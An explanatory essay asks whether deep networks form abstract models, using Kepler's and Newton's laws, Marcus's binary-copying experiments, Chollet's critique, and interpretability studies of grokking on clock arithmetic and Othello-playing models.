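# Can deep networks form abstract models? Extrapolation, explanation and trust

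## The claim and the terms it uses

A deep network is a computer program that uses a very large number of adjustable values to turn an input into a prediction. A training procedure sets these values by fitting examples, rather than a person writing them down as rules. Deep networks now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of protein molecules and continue written text, in many cases more accurately than the methods scientists had built by hand. A long-standing criticism is that a network can accurately predict a complicated system without forming an abstract model of it. An abstract model here means something like the law of gravity, which consists of a handful of quantities and a rule relating them.

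Critics tend to present several claims as a single thought, though some could be true without the others. They say that deep networks predict high-dimensional systems well but form no abstract model of them. From this they infer that the networks extrapolate badly, meaning that they fail on cases unlike their training examples, and that they cannot explain what they predict. They conclude that people should put only limited trust in the networks.

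Hardly anyone disputes the part about prediction. The part about abstract models is a factual claim about what training produces, and it could be true of some networks and not others. Each "therefore" needs its own test, because the inference could fail even if everything before it were true. A network that contains no compact law might still handle a new case that shares enough with the old ones. People also rely on many things they cannot fully explain. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of medicine, which gets reliable results from a partial understanding of the mechanisms involved.

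The medical-imaging researcher Elton (2020) made nearly the whole chain of claims in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*. He argued that networks interpolate smoothly between data points instead of extracting a few high-level rules, and that this makes them hard to interpret and likely to fail when they extrapolate. Rather than reject networks as untrustworthy, he proposed ones that output an explanation along with each decision, plus a "warning light" for inputs outside the range of the training data. The neuroscientist Zador (2026) gives a more recent version, about theory, in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* He describes a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger body of observations, and he worries that networks make predictions without producing such a description.

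### What a deep network is

The input to a network is a list of numbers. A small grey photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, becomes a list of 784 brightness values. The network's first layer multiplies each value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this many times in parallel with different weights. Each sum then passes through a simple bend, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the results become the input to the next layer. "Deep" just means that there are several layers. Written out for three of them, the whole network is the function

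f(x) = W₃ · r(W₂ · r(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃, with r(z) = max(0, z),

where the W's hold the weights and the b's the constants. Without the bend r, the layers would collapse into one straight-line formula. With it, the function can take almost any shape. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, fitted a network with two inner layers of 24 units each to an artificial landscape with a peak and a crater, and the fitted surface consists of many flat facets joined at their edges.

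Training starts from arbitrary weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. No one specifies which quantities matter or what sort of rule the network should learn, so what a trained network contains is an open question.

"High-dimensional" refers to the length of the input list. Each number counts as one dimension, so the small photograph is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a description of the whole atmosphere, with temperature, wind and humidity at every place and height, can have millions. Spaces like these are too big for examples to fill. Even if each pixel had only ten possible levels of brightness, there would be 10⁷⁸⁴ possible photographs, and any real collection would contain only a tiny fraction of them. A network that predicts well in such a space must therefore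 be exploiting some regularity in the data, and the dispute is about what kind of regularity it is.

A network might simply memorize its training examples, and developers routinely check for this. They keep part of their data, the test set, out of training and score the finished network on it. A network that had only memorized its examples would score poorly. But the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Machine-learning researchers call the range and frequency of cases behind the training examples the training distribution, and a good test score is direct evidence only about further cases from that distribution.

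For example, Mitchell (2025) recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* how researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on the kinds of photograph in its training data, but the researchers then noticed that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because photographs with rulers in their dataset were more often of malignant lesions. Held-out photographs from the same dataset would have the same pattern, so the shortcut would raise the test score too, and exposing it would take photographs from another source.

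Something similar happened to a network that Verily, a Google sister company, built to detect retinopathy, an eye disease. Elton (2020) reports in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* that the network matched human diagnosticians in the laboratory but did very poorly in field trials in Thailand, where the lighting was bad, the images had lower resolution, and some were stitched together from several pictures. Such a difference between training cases and cases in use is usually called distribution shift. Elton objects that "generalization" conventionally means doing well on new cases from the same distribution, while the critics care about doing well across distributions. It would help if users could at least tell when they had left the training distribution, but according to Nguyen there is no robust general way to do that.

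### Kepler's law and Newton's law

The standard comparison for what networks supposedly lack comes from astronomy. Kepler found geometric patterns that predict where planets will be, and Newton found laws that explain those patterns and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to frame its experiments.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's period T, the time it takes to go round the Sun, to its average distance a from the Sun. With T in years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance,

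T² = a³.

Mars has a = 1.524. The cube is 3.54, its square root is 1.88, and Mars does take 1.88 years to orbit the Sun. For a planet at distance 1 from a star with twice the Sun's mass, Kepler's law, applied unchanged, gives a period of one year, because it calculates the period from distance alone.

Newton's law of gravity has the star's mass in it. A star of mass M pulls on a planet of mass m with the force GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. Keeping a planet on a circle of radius a with period T requires a force of 4π²ma/T². Setting the two equal, the planet's own mass drops out and T² = 4π²a³/(GM). With M in multiples of the Sun's mass the constants vanish as well:

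T² = a³/M.

For M = 1 this is Kepler's law. For M = 2 and a = 1 it gives T = √0.5 years, or about 258 days. Kepler's law gives one year, which is 41 per cent too long.

No test on the Sun's own planets would have given much warning of that. For those planets the two laws agree to within one part in two thousand, even for Jupiter, the heaviest. Suppose someone trained a network on the planets and comets of the Sun, with distance as the input and period as the output. It could score superbly on held-out comets and would still give one year for the planet of the heavier star, exactly as Kepler's formula does. The central mass never varied in its examples, so nothing in them could reveal that mass matters. (Newton was better placed. He had the moons of Jupiter and Saturn and the Earth's own Moon to go on, and these circle bodies of quite different masses.)

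An abstract model is a small set of variables that leaves out most of a system's detail, together with a rule relating them that applies across many cases and can be used to answer questions about changed conditions. Mitchell uses "world model" in nearly this sense, though the term often covers any internal representation of a system's state, however detailed, that is used to predict what the system does. Three tests go with the definition of an abstract model.

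One is compression. A list of a thousand orbits with their periods contains two thousand numbers, and anyone who knows Kepler's law can discard half of them. Freeborn states the condition as L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), meaning that the length of the hypothesis, plus the length of whatever the data still contain once the hypothesis is given, must be less than the length of the data alone. He adds that this is not sufficient. The rule "malignant if there is a ruler" is short and also shortens the description of the training photographs, but it is wrong.

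Transfer is the test of whether the same model works for a new kind of task. Newton's law yields the force on a planet, the height of tides and the fall of an apple, none of which appears in Kepler's formula. The ruler rule doesn't help with any other question about skin.

The remaining test is whether a model still gives correct answers when conditions change. Mitchell borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that sorts models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table is at the bottom because it holds answers only to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Neither can show what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A gravitational simulator can, and so can the formula above, which gives an orbit of about 356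 days for a planet at the Earth's distance from the heavier Sun.

By these tests Kepler's law is already an abstract model, if a limited one. It ignores what planets are made of, how large they are and how they pull on one another, and it works well at distances for which Kepler had no data. The farthest planet he knew was Saturn, at 9.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Neptune, discovered more than two centuries after his death, is at 30.07 times the Earth's distance, and the law gives its correct period of 165 years. Newton's law is limited too. It does not explain a small part of Mercury's motion, which Einstein's theory does. Freeborn therefore treats understanding as a ladder. It starts with Tycho Brahe, who had accurate positions and could fill in the gaps between them, and goes up through Kepler and Newton to Gauss, for whom the inverse-square form of the force followed from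 the way a field spreads out in three dimensions.

It is therefore more useful to ask which variables a network has learned, how many tasks it reuses them in, and which changes of condition it handles correctly. Whether it has an abstract model is probably too blunt a question. Kepler's law also weakens the case for linking abstraction to extrapolation, even without considering networks. The law is very compact, and it extrapolates well to new distances but not at all to new masses. If a compact rule is correct, it extrapolates along the variables it contains.

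### Between the examples and beyond them

In everyday use, interpolation means estimating a value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, makes much the same distinction and adds that networks generally need a lot of data, and test cases similar to the training cases, so that they can interpolate new answers between old ones.

A crude example shows why the difference matters. A straight line through just the Earth (distance 1, period 1) and Jupiter (distance 5.2, period 11.9) gives Mars, which lies between them, a period of 2.35 years, a quarter too long. For Neptune, far beyond Jupiter, it gives 76 years, less than half the true figure. Drawing the line through more planets between the Earth and Jupiter would reduce the error for Mars but do little for Neptune, because the line would still not be fitted to any data that far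 out.

Scientists who build models mostly take the contrast between interpolation and extrapolation for granted. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of mathematical models of heart cells, accepts that curve fitting may be enough for interpolation but prefers physical laws and mechanisms for extrapolation, provided the model represents them accurately enough. Kepler's law at the heavier star is an example of a model that doesn't meet this condition. For networks, the exact definitions of interpolation and extrapolation are in dispute, largely because "between" is hard to define in a space of several hundred dimensions.

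The word "interpolate" can also mislead. Statisticians say that a model "interpolates" its training data when it reproduces every training example exactly, and they call the size at which a network first manages this the interpolation threshold. This definition doesn't cover what the network does between or beyond those examples. The formula T² = a³, for example, passes through every error-free data point for the Sun's planets and also extrapolates to Neptune. Elton writes in his paper on self-explaining AI that the use of interpolation implies an inability to extrapolate. That inference needs another premise, which he supplies. He says that networks fit their data locally, so that each prediction depends on nearby examples, much as if the network were looking up its nearest neighbours. Much of the dispute is about whether that premise is true.

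### Explaining the phenomenon and explaining the network

"Cannot explain" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks why Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun may want an explanation of the phenomenon. The Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance, so a planet farther out moves more slowly along a longer path. Or the person may want to know why a network gave 1.88 and not some other number, which would be explained by its weights, its training examples and the features of the input that made a difference. In machine learning, "explainability" usually refers to explaining the network.

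Explaining how a model produces its outputs is different from explaining the phenomenon it models, and we can have either explanation without the other. A look-up table of planetary periods is completely transparent, since it returned 1.88 because 1.88 was the entry for Mars, but it explains nothing about planets. Conversely, a network might compute something equivalent to Newton's law in a form so tangled that nobody could find it there. Physicists could still use Newton's law to explain the orbits, but they couldn't explain how the network works.

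In practice people often want both. Elton describes a network that he and his colleagues trained to mark the first lumbar vertebra (L1) in CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by working down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. The network tended to be brittle, so Elton suspected that it relied on a cruder cue, such as a bright object just above the kidneys. An account of the network would show which cue it used, but a radiologist needs an account of the anatomy to judge whether that cue will be reliable in the next patient. Zador complains that his own field, neuroscience, may end up with neither, because neuroscientists did not understand the brain to begin with and now have a model of it that they do not understand.

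## The case that deep networks only fit curves

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a precise reason why training would produce a network that only interpolates, rather than one that learns a general rule. The formula y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, because x is a variable, a placeholder whose contents are all treated the same way. Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time had no variables, and so could not learn a rule that holds for every case from a limited set of examples.

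People can easily complete "a blicket is a ..." even if they have never met the word "blicket". Marcus trained a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and it could not do this. In some runs it continued with "rose" or "tulip". The human ability doesn't seem to need deliberate reasoning. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes experiments in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then attended longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which keeps it, although every word in both was new to them.

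### Copying a number

Marcus's best-known test uses a simpler task than language, which is to copy a number written in binary digits. In four digits, 3 is 0011 (a two and a one), and every even number ends in 0. The 1998 experiments used ten-digit numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy every one, but a network trained only on the even numbers turned the final 1 of odd numbers into a 0. *Deep Learning* gives the example f(15) = 14. Marcus tried other learning rates, more units and more layers, but none helped.

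Four digits are enough to show why. Take a stripped-down network with no inner layers, in which each output digit is a weighted sum of the four input digits plus a constant. The last output digit is

y₄ = w₄₁x₁ + w₄₂x₂ + w₄₃x₃ + w₄₄x₄ + b₄.

After each example, training changes the weights by

Δw₄ᵢ = η · (t₄ − y₄) · xᵢ,

where t₄ is the correct last digit and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. All eight even numbers, from 0000 to 1110, have x₄ = 0 and t₄ = 0. The change to w₄₄ is therefore always a multiple of zero, and w₄₄ stays at its small starting value, say 0.1. The other three weights and the constant shrink to zero, because the correct answer was 0 every time. Now give the network 0011. Its last output is 0.1, which rounds to 0. The other three output units have had both 0s and 1s to copy, and they get their digits right. The network returns 0010, turning 3 into 2.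 Marcus's own four-digit network had an inner layer, and it generally returned 1110 for 1111.

The formula for the last digit's weights contains t₄ but not t₁, t₂ or t₃, so success at copying the first three digits has no effect on the fourth. Training in effect solves four separate problems. An inner layer links these problems a little because all the outputs use the same inner units, but each output still has to learn its own connections from that layer. Prior experience with the last digit didn't help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. The network did not extend the reversal to odd numbers.

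Marcus himself stresses that none of this is an error in the mathematics. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the eight examples equally well. People choose the first rule, but the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to settle on when the data leave the choice open, leads it to the second. Kepler's law fails at the heavier star for the same reason. The copying case looks worse for the network only because the other three columns give a person a strong hint about the fourth.

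### What removes the failure

One remedy is to encode the number as a single value instead of four binary digits. If the network is y = wx + b, the examples 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 fix w at 1 and b at 0, and the network then copies 3, 15 and every other number. Copying 3 now looks like interpolation, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. In binary, 3 lies outside what Marcus calls the training space, the set of inputs whose every digit appeared in the same position during training. Whether the network must "extrapolate" to reach 3 thus depends on the encoding. Marcus accepts this, and says that flat claims such as "Multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules" are incorrect (multilayer perceptrons are the plain layered networks described above). *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise ties a learner's ability to tell whether two unfamiliar symbols are the same to how it receives its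 inputs and how it is trained.

Another remedy keeps the four digits but makes all four output units use the same two numbers:

yⱼ = w · xⱼ + b.

This is called weight sharing. One example of a 0 copied as 0, in any column, fixes b at 0, and one example of a 1 copied as 1 fixes w at 1. The last column uses the values learned from the others, so the network correctly copies 0011 as 0011. In 1998 Marcus considered nearly the same design, a one-digit copier that slides along the input. He agreed that it works, but argued that it is really a small computer program ("for each digit, copy it") built out of network parts. Image networks have long used weight sharing, under the name convolution, so that they can recognize a shape learned in one corner of a picture when it appears in another. *Deep Learning* grants that convolution solves this one class of problem, but denies that it is a general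 solution.

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, goes further. It calculates from the input which positions to read from and passes their contents along, using the same weights at every position. This is close to what completing "a blicket is a ..." requires, which is finding the earlier word and repeating it, whatever it is. Language models also split rare words into familiar fragments, so "blicket" is less new to them than it was to Marcus's network, which had one unit for each whole word. A network with attention can easily learn the general rule, but training may still settle on a different one. Language models also receive information about each item's position, and the rule "write 0 in fourth place" still fits all eight even numbers.

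Marcus's considered claim is consistent with all this. He holds that networks can have variables if a designer builds in the machinery for them, but that training alone won't create that machinery. Some later critics dropped the exception for built-in machinery. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, writes that networks' failure at extrapolation "is absolute", and doubts that a less local learning rule would fix it. The copier with shared weights is a counterexample to this claim of absolute failure, and it learns by the same error-correcting rule as the network that fails.

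The critics also had evidence from much larger systems. DeepMind's networks outplayed people at Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. But one of the successor systems failed when researchers at the company Vicarious tested it with the paddle slightly higher on the screen. *Deep Learning* also cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding a distracting sentence to a short text cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems from 75 to 36 per cent. Elton recalls that a machine-learning system from his own work, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule. Each of these systems had learned from one narrow kind of data, so their failures are good evidence about narrow training but weaker evidence about networks in general.

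### Deutsch's standard for a good explanation

Elton wanted to know why scientific theories extrapolate so well when fitted models don't, and he took his answer from the physicist David Deutsch. In Deutsch's view, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. An ancient Greek myth attributed the seasons to the periodic sadness of the goddess Demeter. Another god would have explained them equally well, and if the seasons had come at other times, the storyteller could have changed the story to match. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. This explanation leaves the angle adjustable, but given the angle, geometry determines the rest, including that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter.

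*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) applies this standard to every model fitted to data, from a straight line to a deep network. A precisely stated theory can't be adjusted to fit contrary evidence, and Habaraduwa thinks this is also why it has "reach", Deutsch's word for correct predictions far from the original observations. For example, physicists can predict that the Sun will die, though nobody has watched it happen. In his view, a fitted model can generalize only within the distribution of its data.

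The weight w₄₄, for example, can take any value without spoiling the fit to the eight even numbers. More generally, if a function fits some data, adding a second function that is zero at every data point produces a sum that fits just as well. Elton points out that networks trained from different random starting weights may reach the same accuracy while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses explain the same death in incompatible ways. Elton proposes measuring "internal variability" by the size of the set of equally accurate models. His "external variability" is how much a model has to change to fit new data. A good theory scores low on both. He admits that both are hard to measure, and the exact version of external variability is impossible to compute.

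All this sounds a good deal like a preference for simplicity. Deutsch denies that they are the same, because "Demeter did it" is a simple explanation and a highly variable one. Kepler's law offers a cleaner test. Consider the family of formulas

T² = a³/Mᵖ.

For the Sun's planets M = 1, so every value of p fits. The simplest choice is p = 0, which removes the mass and leaves Kepler's law, but it is wrong for the heavier star. In Newton's theory p has to be 1. The pull on a planet must be proportional to the planet's mass, or heavy and light planets at the same distance would have different periods. The planet also pulls on the star as hard as the star pulls on the planet, so the force must depend on the star's mass in the same way. Setting p = 2 would mean giving up one of these principles, and many other observations support both. The formula that works for the heavier star is the one that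 is hard to vary, not the simplest one that fits the Sun's planets.

But the contrast between simplicity and Deutsch's standard depends on which data are counted. If they include falling apples, the tides and the moons of Jupiter, Newton's law is the shortest account of them all, so simplicity favours it too. The Demeter example is also weak, because the myth gives no dates or temperatures. Those would still have to be listed in full, so the myth fails Freeborn's compression condition despite being short. Elton counts consistency with established knowledge among the things that make a theory hard to vary, which is close to asking for the simplest account of everything known rather than of one set of measurements. Deutsch's standard is probably less distinct from simplicity than he says, but it does correct the mistake of looking for the simplest model of the training data alone.

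A trained network can meet the standard, though the example here, the copier with shared weights, is trivial. The standard should measure how many different functions would have fitted the data. Swapping two units in an inner layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the function unchanged, so it can't count against the network, any more than renaming the symbols in Newton's law counts against the law. The copier passes because two examples fix both its numbers.

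Habaraduwa's own history of the subject contains a better example. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi lost sight of the asteroid Ceres in the glare of the Sun after 22 observations. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted six numbers to the observations and predicted where Ceres would reappear, and astronomers found it close to that position. Habaraduwa treats this as prediction without explanation, but the six numbers described an orbit that obeyed Kepler's laws. Gauss's fit extrapolated because he was using the right kind of curve. Deutsch's objection therefore applies to flexible models fitted to narrow data, not to all curve-fitting. How much freedom very broad training data leave a large network is an empirical question. Elton mentions the researcher Christopher Olah's speculation that networks would start to form "crisp abstractions" as they grew, but calls it questionable given how brittle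 their learned features were in 2020.

### Local and extreme generalization

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building networks, made a more geometric version of the case in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017). He describes a network as a chain of simple, continuous transformations that together map one space onto another, and compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper one small movement at a time. He says such a mapping is reliable only if a learnable continuous transformation exists and the training examples sample it densely.

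He calls the result local generalization, because the mapping soon stops making sense as inputs move away from the training data. What people have is extreme generalization, the ability to handle situations they have never experienced with very little new data or none. His example is a rocket to the Moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings. Engineers have a physical model, so they can calculate the settings and succeed within a few attempts. In the same way, a network steering a human body through a city would have to "die" many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and would have to relearn most of it in the next city. Chollet thought that abstract models were best written as computer programs, and that machines would need to learn reusable programs to get past these limits. (He later devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to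 test adaptation to unfamiliar tasks, on which AI systems' scores have since risen steeply.)

Continuity contributes less to this argument than it seems to. Kepler's law is a continuous mapping from distance to period, and it works for planets far outside Kepler's data. Even sorting, which Chollet says networks find tremendously difficult to learn, is continuous. With the bend r(z) = max(0, z) that most networks use, two numbers a and b come out in order as

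smaller = a − r(a − b), larger = b + r(a − b).

For a = 5 and b = 3, the bend gives 2, and the formulas return 3 and 5. They work for every pair of numbers, however large. A very small network can therefore contain a sorting rule for all cases, and the hard part is getting training to find it. Chollet's argument depends mainly on dense sampling.

### What the critics said networks could not do

As part of his argument, Chollet predicted that nobody could train a network to read a description of a software product and produce the code, even with a dataset of millions of such descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers wrote from it. He said that programming, the scientific method, long-term planning and "algorithmic-like data manipulation" were out of reach for deep networks, "no matter how much data you throw at them", and he expected larger networks to help only superficially.

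The prediction about software was wrong. Language models are deep networks, and people now routinely use them to produce working programs from plain descriptions. They can also write a sorting program, although this is not the same as sorting a long list in the network's own layers. The prediction about planning was partly wrong too, since language models can now carry out software tasks with many steps, though not reliably.

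Deep networks have improved just as much at everyday reasoning. *Deep Learning* listed questions that, as far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer with deep learning, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad from a polyester shirt. Elton added the question of what happens to hot sauce after ten tenfold dilutions (one part in ten billion is left), and reported that the language model GPT-2 was very bad at such questions and that GPT-3 still had trouble with them. Current chatbots answer these questions easily. Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. A chatbot given that definition can now apply it to a new family.

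Other items on the lists are still open or hard to judge. Marcus wanted a robot that could put up tents or assemble shelves from instructions, and progress on this has been much slower than with text. Tsimenidis said that a robot would never discover gravity from an apple falling on its head, because networks register regularities but never propose an unseen cause for them. A chatbot that explains gravity fluently doesn't refute him, because it learned from people who already had the theory.

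The critics' claims differ in strength. Marcus began most of the limitations on his list with "thus far", and offered several of the tasks as challenges for the field. Chollet's "no matter how much data" was a much stronger claim. Elton went further still and wrote that some kinds of extrapolation will "always be out of reach", but he tied this claim to the discovery of new scientific theories, and chatbots' success with household questions is little evidence about that.

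A failed forecast also doesn't show which step of the argument behind it was wrong. The internet holds an enormous amount of code along with text describing it, so the training data may have become dense enough that a request for a new program lies close to many old ones. In that case Chollet underestimated how much the data could cover, and local generalization remains a fair description of what networks do. Training may instead have produced rules that the network reuses in unfamiliar cases, which would make his main premise false. The forecast could also have failed because language models run in a loop. A model produces one fragment of text, takes it back in as input and repeats the process, and many systems also let it run its code and read the error messages. Chollet's smooth mapping describes a single pass through the network, and a loop of discrete choices around it is already closer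 to the programs he recommended.

His rocket example shows why success at a task can't settle whether a network has learned a rule or only fitted a curve. A language model can now write a respectable trajectory calculation without any trial launches, so his estimate of thousands or millions no longer holds. But the model was trained on texts that already explain the physics, so its success leaves open whether a network could derive the laws of motion from a record of launches. To find out, researchers need to change a condition that was fixed in training, as Marcus did with the last digit, or look inside the network for the rule itself.

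## The case that networks form abstract models inside

The clearest evidence that training can produce a rule comes from a network small enough for researchers to work out nearly everything it does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The network had to add any two numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours.

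There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30 per cent (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, much as each word had its own unit in Marcus's early networks, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network was a transformer, a type built around attention. It had one attention layer followed by 512 units with the usual nonlinear activation.

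The network soon got every training pair right, but for a long time it got most of the withheld pairs wrong, as a network that had memorized its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking". Looking up the nearest training example would not explain the jump. Freeborn points out that the withheld pairs are not near the training pairs in any straightforward sense, and that pairs next to each other in the addition table have different answers.

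### Addition as rotation

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, add the angles and read off the sum. On a clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network doesn't store an angle as a number of degrees. It stores the cosine and sine, which give the position of the clock hand's tip. If w is the angle for one hour, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and two identities from school trigonometry then give the position for the sum:

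cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb).

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which place the hand at 60°. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, its neighbour 3 gets 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

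With 113 hours on the clock, the neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore combines several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. In the main experiment it used five, and adding 1 to a number turned their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle. Each clock gives the right answer a score of 1, for a total of 5. Their scores for its neighbour vary, and add up to about −2 if the clocks count equally.

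Nobody designed this method; Nanda and colleagues found it by studying the trained weights, then tested their account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the network's error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten quantities that hold the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score. These removals are better evidence than the regular pattern in the weights, because they show that the network's answers depend on the rotation.

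### How the rule replaced the memorized answers

The network learned gradually, even though its test accuracy jumped suddenly. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and without them. It memorized for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the rotation while its test accuracy stayed low. The memorized answers faded only after that, and test accuracy rose sharply.

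The cause seems to be weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to make up for the shrinking. The rotation handles all the pairs with smaller weights than the memorized answers need, so it gradually replaced them. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network never got past memorizing. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) instead restricts the network's design so that it has less freedom to memorize.

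Both the memorized list and the rotation fitted the 3,830 training pairs, just as two rules fitted the even numbers in Marcus's copying task. This time the network's inductive bias favoured the general rule. Marcus could reply that attention is the sort of built-in machinery he always made an exception for, although the network learned the circle during training. The comparison with his task is also imperfect. The pairs were chosen at random and each number appeared in about 68 of them, so the network never had to handle a number it hadn't seen, whereas Marcus's network had never seen a 1 in the last place.

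The rule covers every pair in the table but no number outside it. The network has no symbol for 113 or 500, and a newly added symbol would have no learned angle. The weights also fix the size of the clock, so the network can't switch to a clock with 97 hours, much as Kepler's law can't adjust to a heavier star. The network passes the compression test very well but can do almost nothing when conditions change. Freeborn repeated the experiment with 60 per cent of the pairs and also found no sign that the network had learned arithmetic in general.

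*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that did clock addition with pictures instead of symbols. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings led to quite different mechanisms.

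Failing to find a rule in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one, as multiplication on the clock shows. Networks learned it, but when researchers looked for rotations they found a jumble of all the frequencies, which for some time looked like a counterexample. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the jumble came from looking in the wrong variables, and the network was turning multiplication into addition. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means multiplying 3² by 3³, which can be done by adding the exponents. This gives 3⁵, or 5, which is where 12 falls on the clock. When the researchers relabelled each number by its exponent, they again found a few clean rotations.

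### Reading the board in Othello

Clock arithmetic is a favourable case because it has few inputs and a neat mathematical structure. The board game Othello is less tidy. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs far from the last move, some of which may have changed colour several times.

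Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network was given only lists of the squares played, with no board or rules, and was trained to predict the next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. They then trained a copy on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't simply have memorized sequences.

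Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the 512 activity values for each of the three possibilities and predicts the one with the largest sum. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer and a nonlinear step got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

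Nanda and others re-examined the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). As Freeborn recounts, they found that linear probes work well after all if they predict "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m · t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product in all four combinations, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even if m and t are both easy to read. The labels "mine" and "theirs" are also simpler, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

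The result seems to hold across different kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

### What a probe leaves open

A successful linear probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Researchers train a probe to pick up any trace of a quantity, and internal activity contains many traces of the input that have no effect on the output. Even on the untrained Othello network, linear probes got only about 27 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 47 per cent for always answering "empty". Nearly all of that network's moves were illegal, so the information was present but did not help it choose legal moves. Similarly, the first layer of the clock network represented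 numbers at six frequencies, and a probe could probably read the sixth accurately, but the later layers made significant use of only the other five.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity and checked how this affected the moves it predicted. For example, if the probe read a square as white, they adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read it as black, without changing the list of moves the network had received. Later layers partly restored the original reading because they could draw on activity that the researchers had not edited, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each following layer.

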